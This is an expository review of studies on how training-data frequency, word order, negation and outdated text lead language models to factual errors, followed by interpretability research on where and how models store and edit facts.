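Frequency can lead a model to a wrong answer when a false report is widely copied, when a common answer displaces a rarer correct one, when an outdated value appears more often than its replacement, or when a memorised fact overrides the text in a prompt. Some other errors look like effects of frequency but depend mainly on something else, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence.

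### Common answers that displace rare ones

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an error DeepSeek-V3 made when asked who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. The researchers call this error knowledge overshadowing. Kaplan's name often appears near the words "scaling laws", and the rest of the title, which identifies the right paper, had too little influence on the answer.

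Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had already produced such errors on purpose. They fine-tuned five models on questions about when and where invented events happened. One answer, such as a particular city, was 10 to 100 times as common as the other. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to a question whose correct answer was the rare one. The table gives that rate as a percentage of the rate at which the model gave the common answer correctly.

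| Model and question | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, dates | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, places | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Pythia-410M, dates | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Pythia-410M, places | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

The models had trained on the rare facts too, so missing facts do not explain these errors.

The 2025 paper turned the pattern into a formula. If P is the ratio of common to rare examples, the error rate is

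R = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Zhang and colleagues propose the same form for model size and for the length of the shared part of a question relative to the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", for instance, "singer" is one word out of seven, and a model completed the sentence with "Kim Jong Un".

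The formula's constants were fitted on models trained from scratch on random tokens. Its predictions of the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language were off by an average of 8.0 percent of the measured rate. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because its predictions rise without limit and an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, two models had reached that maximum at a ratio of 100 to 1. The evidence on model size is thin. Across five Pythia models in those experiments, the average error rate rose only from 77.3 percent at 160 million parameters to 82.1 percent at 2.8 billion.

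The result also depends on when training stops. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained repeatedly on the same artificial text. The error rate rose to nearly 100 percent and then fell. Early in training, the common facts account for most of the loss, so the model learns them first. The rare facts then make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the model starts to learn them. Larger models made the errors earlier but recovered faster. A larger dataset, which contained more rare facts, slowed the recovery. Pretraining on the web repeats a rare fact far fewer times than these experiments did, so a model trained that way may never reach the recovery stage for many rare facts.

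Overshadowing is one of the few errors that become more common as the subject becomes better known. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of Llama-3-8B by the popularity of the subject on Wikipedia. Wrong answers that came from an association with the subject made up 1 percent of answers for the least popular subjects and 14 percent for the most popular. Other wrong answers fell from 94 to 34 percent, and correct ones rose from 5 to 52 percent. More exposure to a subject thus improved accuracy overall but also gave the model more associations that could mislead it. In an example of such an error from *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a model named the Japanese novelist Yukio Mishima as the winner of the 1968 Nobel Prize in Literature, with an average confidence of 0.991. The winner was Yasunari Kawabata, another Japanese novelist.

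In the controlled experiments, overshadowing is a form of base-rate guessing, since the model gives the answer that is common for questions with the same wording. Small models made a similar error for Smith and colleagues when they invented references with common surnames. Overshadowing is also a problem for the strong form of the frequency account, because the chance of a correct answer depends on how often the training text states other, similar facts. A database query for the full title would return Yi Tay or nothing, regardless of how many papers on scaling laws the table held.

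### Choosing between two names

A question can also contain both possible answers, as when someone asks whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in the training text of OLMo 2 and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil is about 15 times the size. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how models learn to answer such questions. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to test whether the number of times each name had appeared so far, the order of the names in the question, or the true values best predicted the model's choice.

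Models went through the same stages in the same order. They first picked the more frequent name, then favoured the name in a particular position in the question, and some later began to pick the right answer. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 learned to compare countries by area after about 400 billion tokens of training, and the 13-billion version after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion versions never learned to do so.

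The more frequent name is a reasonable first guess for the larger country, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text. But the largest model also preferred the more frequent name on questions where it is usually wrong. At that model's first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller, poorer or otherwise lower-valued item.

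Chan and colleagues also trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on text in which all the countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and the models learned the task sooner. This is direct evidence that uneven frequency causes the shortcut, although selecting text this way also changes its topics. The shortcut resembles base-rate guessing, since the model uses how common a name is instead of facts about it, whereas a database would compare the two countries' recorded areas.

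Recent commercial models still make mistakes when choosing between two names, but the fame of the people named does not explain these mistakes. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. One of their examples describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as possible answers.

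| Model | Errors with little or no reasoning (percent) | Errors with more reasoning (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 |

Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have improved its score. The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. In 36 to 80 percent of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model answered both simpler questions correctly, so it could supply the facts it needed but did not use them in the comparison.

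In every setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With more reasoning, for instance, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2 percent of the time in these cases and 13.5 percent of the time in the others. A general preference for famous names would have produced the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues suspect a narrower cause, a strong association between one scientist and a particular prize, institution or field. They could not check this because the training text of these models is not public.

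Results from multiple-choice tests are more mixed. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed only the wrong options for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3 percent when all the wrong options had fewer Wikipedia page views than the right one, and 58.7 percent when all had more. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6 to 55.4 percent. The much smaller Llama-3-8B showed no such drop, scoring 44.9 and 45.5 percent. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name can be easy to rule out if it has little to do with the question. They also report strong correlations between popularity and error, but these are weak evidence of a preference for popularity, because when every wrong option is more popular than the right one, any mistake will look like such a preference.

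### Popular misconceptions

The errors described so far can occur even when all the training text is true. A model can also learn a false statement because people often repeat it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

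TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. For example, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

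Larger models scored lower partly because they learn the statements in their training text better, including the false ones. The scoring also favored small models, because it counts "No comment" and irrelevant but true remarks as truthful, and small models gave less informative answers. The score of 58 percent is also misleadingly high, since only 21 percent of that model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's.

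The researchers had dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so they had to check whether the remaining ones were merely confusing. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than small ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size on the original questions, even though the researchers had not used them to select those questions. These results support the explanation that the models had learned popular falsehoods. But Lin and colleagues did not count how often the true and false answers appeared in the training text, so the test cannot show how much more common than the truth a misconception must be before a model repeats it.

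*TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods* suggested that fine-tuning would help more than larger models trained in the same way, and GPT-4's results were consistent with this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model did only slightly better on the TruthfulQA benchmark than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with post-training. A plausible reason is that the web also contains many corrections of popular myths. The model may already have learned from these that breaking a mirror does not bring bad luck, so post-training may only have to make that answer more probable.

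The finding that larger models are less truthful is now mainly of historical interest. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that truthfulness falls as reasoning improves only in base models below a certain size. The two rise together in models above that size, which include all the frontier models it compares. Small models still repeat myths. In *TriEval* (2026), Llama 3 8B got 12 of 30 TruthfulQA questions right and Mistral 7B got 19, with widely repeated myths causing the most trouble. Claude Haiku scored zero, but only because it wrote explanations instead of the single letter the scoring program required. High scores by newer models also need some caution, because the questions and answers have been online since 2021 and may be in the training text.

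The exposure effect also produces these errors, because a model learns false statements from repetition just as it learns true ones. A database would contain the myth about mirrors only if an editor had entered it, and deleting that entry would remove it.

### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked who her son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name.

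"The Reversal Curse" first tested GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a made-up film. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Some facts always had the name first, and others the description. When the question followed the order of the training text, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time and the right description 50 percent of the time. In the opposite order, accuracy was at or near zero, and GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders did not help.

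The second experiment used real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When the researchers asked it for the child of each parent it had named, it was right 33 percent of the time.

Next-token prediction explains the difference. A sentence with "Tom Cruise" before "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to make her name more probable after his, but does not directly train it to predict his name after hers. A database stores the pair once, and a query can search either column.

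Frequency does play a part in the experiment on real people, since people write about Cruise far more often than about his mother, and texts that mention both probably tend to start with him. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the invented facts had equally many wordings whichever way the question ran, yet accuracy depended almost entirely on the order. The reversal curse is therefore neither base-rate guessing nor a simple exposure effect. If exposure matters here, its direction matters too, so a useful count of how often a fact appears would have to separate the two orders, just as Gaber and colleagues' results require separate counts for each language.

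Newer models still have the problem to some extent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 3 Pro, lists the direction of the question among the causes of failed recall.

### Ignored negation and guesses from names

Kassner and Schütze found in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) that models such as BERT hardly distinguished between "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", and would complete both with "fly". Putting an irrelevant word first could also mislead a model, so that it was likely to continue "Talk? Birds can" with "talk".

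Later and larger models also ignored negation. When Zhang and colleagues asked an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. In their 2024 fine-tuning experiments, negation produced some of the highest error rates. With 10 positive examples for each negative one, Llama-2-7B gave the positive question's answer to the negative question 72.7 percent as often as it gave that answer to the positive question. At 100 to 1, the figure was 83.0 percent.

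Negation in a prompt can have more effect on larger models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models a false statement about a country's capital, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They compared this with a prompt saying that the capital was *not* London. Adding "not" made little difference to a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but it made the version with 12 billion parameters 42 percentage points less likely to choose the city in the statement.

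When a model ignores "not", it gives the usual completion of the remaining words, which is close to base-rate guessing. The word "Talk?" misleads the model because it is in the prompt, and its effect has little to do with how often birds and talking appear together in the training text. In a database query, the NOT operator selects exactly the records that the condition would otherwise exclude, and a stray word causes a syntax error.

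Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze argued in *E-BERT* (2020) that some of BERT's apparent knowledge came from the way names look. A model can guess that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian or was born in Italy, and that Apple makes the Apple Watch. When they removed such easy cases from LAMA, the test by Petroni and colleagues, BERT's accuracy fell sharply. Guessing from a person's name relies on base rates, so it works equally well for someone the model has never encountered.

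Current models rarely claim to know an invented person, but they often mistake one name for another. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on public figures and on altered or made-up names. Claude indicated that it knew 5.1 percent of the made-up people, and Gemini 19.9 percent. When a name closely resembled a famous person's, Claude took it for that person 66.0 percent of the time, and Gemini 95.3 percent. This can be useful, because many users misspell names, but it causes errors when the question is about a less famous person with a similar name. An exact database search would find nobody under the misspelt name, which is less convenient for the user but avoids confusing an obscure person with a famous one.

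### Facts that have changed

Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Statements from those years that Argentina were champions were true when written, and most are still online. A model trained soon after the final would have four years of text describing Argentina as champions and only weeks of text describing Spain that way.

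A model that reproduces the proportions in its training text would therefore still favour Argentina. Dates in the text could help it separate old statements from new ones, but many statements and most questions are undated.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested this using 20,000 questions whose answers change over time, with the correct answer recorded for each year from 2000 to 2023. Llama 2's training text ran to 2022, but the model mostly gave answers from earlier years, such as 2019. Fine-tuning it to answer as of 2022 improved its score by up to 62 percent, which suggests that it had already learned many of the newer answers but gave them too little weight. The study did not count the old and new statements in the training text, so it cannot show that their relative frequency caused the outdated answers. The closest controlled evidence is Krestnikov's, in which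 models favoured the more common of two consistent versions in their training text.

Outdated answers are an example of the exposure effect, since the older value of a fact has had more time to accumulate statements than the newer one. A database that nobody has updated is just as wrong, but a single edit corrects it, and a date column lets it keep both values.

A developer can try to make a similar edit by training the model on the new value. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that such updates also change the model's previously correct answers about related facts. Updates to popular facts did more damage than updates to rare ones. Popular facts were also the most likely to change when the update concerned a related rare fact. Similar names, such as Apple and Apple Corps, did not explain the pattern. Models therefore learn popular facts more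 easily, but later training can still change them, much as Gottesman and colleagues found when they tracked facts that a model forgot.

For recent events, many assistants now search the web, which puts current information in the prompt. The model then has to use that text instead of what it has memorised.

### Memory against the text in the prompt

Fouilhé and colleagues studied this choice in 31 open models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Their main test used the false statements about capitals described above, such as that London is the capital of Poland. They paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries to produce 47,299 prompts. They counted "Warsaw" as relying on memory and "London" as following the prompt. The memorised answer is true in this test, but the same tendency to rely on memory would make a model ignore a correct news report about the World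 Cup.

Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Models also tended to rely more on memory when asked about frequently mentioned countries, though less consistently. In 17 of the 31 models, a country's frequency correlated at least moderately with reliance on memory, and that reliance was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the least frequent tenth. The frequencies came from a general word list because the training text of most of these models is not public.

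Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show the pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, which were trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, may have learned even the rarer capitals so well that frequency no longer matters. They also consider that the word list may not match the training text. A simpler possibility is that the models follow the prompt so consistently that there is hardly any variation for frequency to explain. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0.0 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B 2.1 percent.

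Changing the wording showed how little the standard question reveals about these models. When the researchers replaced it with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", both models gave the memorised capital about 95 percent of the time. Other changes to the prompt also had large effects:

- Stating the false capital twice instead of once made Pythia models of every size follow the prompt in 85 to 97 percent of cases.
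- Replacing the short false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens increased reliance on the prompt in all 31 models, typically by 19 percentage points.
- A paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of following the prompt from 29 to 93 percent, but lowered the rate in many Qwen3 and Ministral models.

Post-training had no consistent effect either. On capitals, it made the instruction-tuned Ministral models 41.4 points more likely to rely on memory and the Qwen3 models 10.0 points less likely. All the models received the prompts as plain text rather than in the chat format that assistants normally use, and they could generate only ten tokens. The results may therefore differ in everyday use, particularly for models designed to reason before answering.

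The link with frequency in 17 models is consistent with an exposure effect, in which facts the model has encountered more often are harder to override. Neither exposure nor base-rate guessing explains the effect of "Of course", since the facts and the model stayed the same. A database returns its stored value even if the user has just supplied a correct, more recent one, which is the opposite of the mistake a model makes when it accepts London.

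Memorized information can cause errors even when a model only has to judge whether one statement follows from another. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, which tested models available in 2023, replaced the original premises with random ones so that the conclusions no longer followed. For instance, the premise that George Bush lived in Texas does not imply the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to accept such an inference when it labeled the conclusion true, and GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely. Word frequency had a separate effect. When the premise used rarer terms than the conclusion, LLaMA-65B was 1.6 times as likely to accept a false inference, and GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely.

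Recent commercial models usually make good use of supplied text when it agrees with what they have learned. When Hu and colleagues included the profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors. The models did less well when a common association suggested the wrong answer. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking. People usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, Gemini was wrong 3.6 percent of the time, GPT 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek 36.4 percent.

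## What studies of the network's internals show about stored facts

Training could produce something that works like a table of facts inside a language model, even though nobody builds one in. Researchers look for this by recording the numbers inside a network while it answers a question, changing some of them and checking whether the answer changes.

A transformer first turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of about a thousand or more numbers. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers (48 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2). Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector, so information accumulates from layer to layer. The network calculates the probabilities for the next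 token from the vector at the last position.

### Keys and values in the feed-forward blocks

Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each block as a store of paired vectors:

output = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Here x is the vector entering the block, k_i is a key and v_i is the value paired with it. The dot product x · k_i multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The function f turns negative dot products into zero. Each key therefore responds to a certain kind of input, and the stronger the response, the more of the paired value the block adds.

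The researchers tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, a key's passages often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a subject, such as television shows. In the upper layers, the word that a value made most likely matched the actual next word of its key's top passage in up to 3.5 percent of pairs, compared with 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

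However, a single pair rarely determined the output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual pairs' predictions.

### From a name to an answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a network recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

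1. In the clean run, the network predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the prediction.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one of the saved vectors. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that vector carried information the network needed.

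In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward output accounted for 6.6 points of recovery and attention for 1.6.

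*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens next in three steps. The researchers blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts per model. The prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple", illustrates the steps.

1. **Enrichment.** The early feed-forward blocks add information about the subject at the last token of its name. By layer 22 of GPT-J, the vector for the American footballer Joe Montana favours words such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". When the researchers cancelled the early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2, the share of such related words fell by about 88 percent. Cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.
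2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention carries information from the other words, such as "is owned by", to the last position. Blocking this path reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent.
3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention draws the requested attribute out of the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject there reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent.

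In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 examples, at least one attention block produced an output whose top word was the final answer. In the subject's vector, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average out of roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the third step selects one attribute from many.

The strongest case for describing factual recall as a lookup is that the subject's name works somewhat like a database key and the relation somewhat like the choice of a column. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) argues for a similar account, in which a network combines the tokens of "Michael Jordan" and then retrieves associated facts from its parameters, such as that he plays basketball.

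However, the role of each type of block varies by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models but found that Qwen models rely more on attention to recall facts.

### What happens when keys overlap

Meng and colleagues treated part of a feed-forward block as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The simplest version stores all its pairs in one matrix by adding them together:

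W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a grid that contains every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. Multiplying the matrix by a query vector k gives

Wk = Σ_i (k_i · k) v_i

so the memory returns every stored value at once, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query.

Suppose the keys have two numbers each, and the values are (1, 0) for Florence and (0, 1) for Rome.

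| Person | Key | Dot product with Dante's key | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | (1, 0) | 1 | Florence |
| A painter | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | Rome |
| A notary | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | Rome |

When the memory holds only Dante and the painter, a query for Dante returns (1, 0.6), a blend in which Florence has the larger value. Adding the notary's pair changes the result to (1, 1.2), so Rome now has the larger value and the memory gives the wrong birthplace for Dante, even though nobody stored anything false about him. Adding a row for the notary to a database table would not change Dante's row.

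More careful training cannot fix this memory, because the keys of the painter and the notary add up to 1.2 times Dante's key. Whatever matrix is used, their outputs therefore add up to 1.2 times his, and if both favour Rome, so must his. A third number in each key would solve the problem by letting the three keys point in independent directions. Real networks have far more dimensions, and non-linear steps that help to separate similar inputs, but they also have to store far more facts. Smith and colleagues base their formula for model size and topic frequency on the same kind of interference.

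The error in the example resembles base-rate guessing, since the memory gives Dante the birthplace common among people with similar keys. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory built from its training examples. Each training step adds outer products to the layer's weight matrix. The same arithmetic can therefore also produce an exposure effect, in which repeated statements of a fact keep strengthening the same association until the model predicts it well.

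An associative memory can also store frequency as a proportion. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix that weights each pair of tokens by the logarithm of the probability that the second follows the first. If the keys barely overlap, a query returns those log-probabilities almost exactly. Like the optimal model of the one-hundred-sentence corpus, such a memory reproduces the proportions in the text, regardless of the total counts.

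*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that one can treat any linear transformation as an associative memory. Describing a block as a memory is therefore not in itself evidence that it stores facts. Evidence has to come from changing the parameters and observing what the model does.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues made such a change with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It picks one feed-forward block and adds a single outer product to its second matrix:

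new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The key k\* is the block's average internal response to the last token of the subject's name across a range of contexts. The researchers then search for a value v\* that makes the new answer probable. C describes how the block's keys usually vary, so that the update can disturb other associations as little as possible. Λ is proportional to the difference between v\* and the matrix's current output for k\*.

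In one test, researchers edited GPT-2 to say, falsely, that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model described Curie as a physician in response to several differently worded prompts, and it gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit. The table shows results for 7,500 false facts. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the model preferred the new answer to the true one. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which it still preferred the true answer.

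| GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| After ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Changing one matrix in the network can replace the model's answer to a particular question, even when the question is reworded, with little effect on its answers about similar subjects. This is good evidence that the parameters contain associations tied to particular names.

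The edits also differ from changes to a database cell. Each edit works in only one direction, so a statement that starts with the Space Needle and one that starts with Seattle and ends with the Space Needle need separate edits. This matches the reversal curse. The edited model also generates made-up details to go with the new fact. In one continuation, it credited Curie with the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

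Editing one fact in a model often fails to update other facts that follow from it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) cites earlier reports that models can recall edited facts but fail to use them in questions that require several steps. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might still say that visitors need dollars. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar gap between reciting a fact and using it after fine-tuning. In a database that links cities to countries and their currencies, changing the Space Needle's city would also change the currency a query returns.

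### Tracing and editing disagree

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing the network should work best at that location. Meng and colleagues averaged results over many facts and found that tracing and editing roughly agreed, with both showing the strongest effects in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues checked for agreement on individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J answered correctly.

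Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Yet using ROME to edit layer 6 achieved, on average, 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. Facts that tracing located more strongly in layer 6 were no easier to edit there, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

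ROME's average success was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so these figures partly reflect how little variation there was for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods. When they tried erasing or strengthening the existing fact, tasks for which its location ought to matter more, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

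They propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to the same vector, a strong enough addition in one layer can override the others' contributions. If so, tracing shows where information about the fact is present during the computation, and editing shows where an intervention can change the output. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also argues against a single storage site.

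### Frequency and simple internal rules

None of these experiments counted how often the facts appeared in training. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, made that connection for 24 kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals and people's mothers. They tested whether a network gets from subject to answer by roughly the same simple rule for every subject:

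o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and o is the final vector, from which the network predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for all subjects of one relation, and the researchers estimated them from eight examples. They then used the rule to alter a subject's vector, for example to make the model complete a sentence about the trumpeter Miles Davis with "guitar". The share of successful changes shows how well the rule describes what the network does.

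In two OLMo models, this share correlated strongly with the average co-occurrence count of a relation's subjects and answers (0.82). The correlations with the counts of subjects alone (0.66) and answers alone (0.59) were weaker. The success rate was consistently above 90 percent once the average co-occurrence count passed a certain level:

| Model | Average co-occurrence count |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
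| GPT-J, 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, the level was the same early and late in training. Chang and colleagues suggest that density matters more than the total count. If so, relations that reached the level only after a long stretch of training should have done worse. The result is only weak evidence against their view because the two studies measured different things.

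These levels are averages for a whole relation, and a model can learn a single fact from far fewer documents. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The simple rule worked for 44 percent of them in the larger OLMo model, yet that model named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when the prompt included five examples. It must have had another way of getting the answer, which Merullo and colleagues did not identify.

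They also reversed the method and tried to estimate word counts from a network's internals. Using a formula fitted on OLMo, they estimated how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten in 65 percent of cases. When they used only the model's accuracy and answer probabilities, 42 percent of estimates were that close. Estimates of co-occurrence counts were barely better than guessing the average, so the method cannot yet replace a search of the training text. Individual estimates can also be far off. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

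### Familiar names and suppressed refusals

Some networks have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, which partly substitutes for the empty result a database returns when it has no matching record. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this signal using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a vector down into a few active features out of many thousands. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

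Some features were active almost exclusively for familiar names, and others almost exclusively for unfamiliar ones, across all four types of entity. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. When the researchers strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature in the chat version of the model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the familiar-name feature made the model invent an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly on average.

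The unfamiliar-name feature also weakened attention from the last position to the name, especially in the parts of the network that extract attributes, so it interferes with the third step of recall. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training uses a signal the base model already has.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses to answer by default, and a feature for known entities suppresses that refusal. It answers when asked about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

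The same thing can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognition suppresses the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Frequent mentions in training text could therefore cause some hallucinations. For example, text that often mentions a person without stating their birthplace could make the name familiar enough that the model answers a question about the birthplace instead of refusing. This link is still a conjecture, because Anthropic did not measure how often the names appeared in training.

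Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* explains that the method follows the steps in a "replacement model", which approximates the original feed-forward blocks with more interpretable components. However, Anthropic performed its interventions on the real model, and the results support the main outline.

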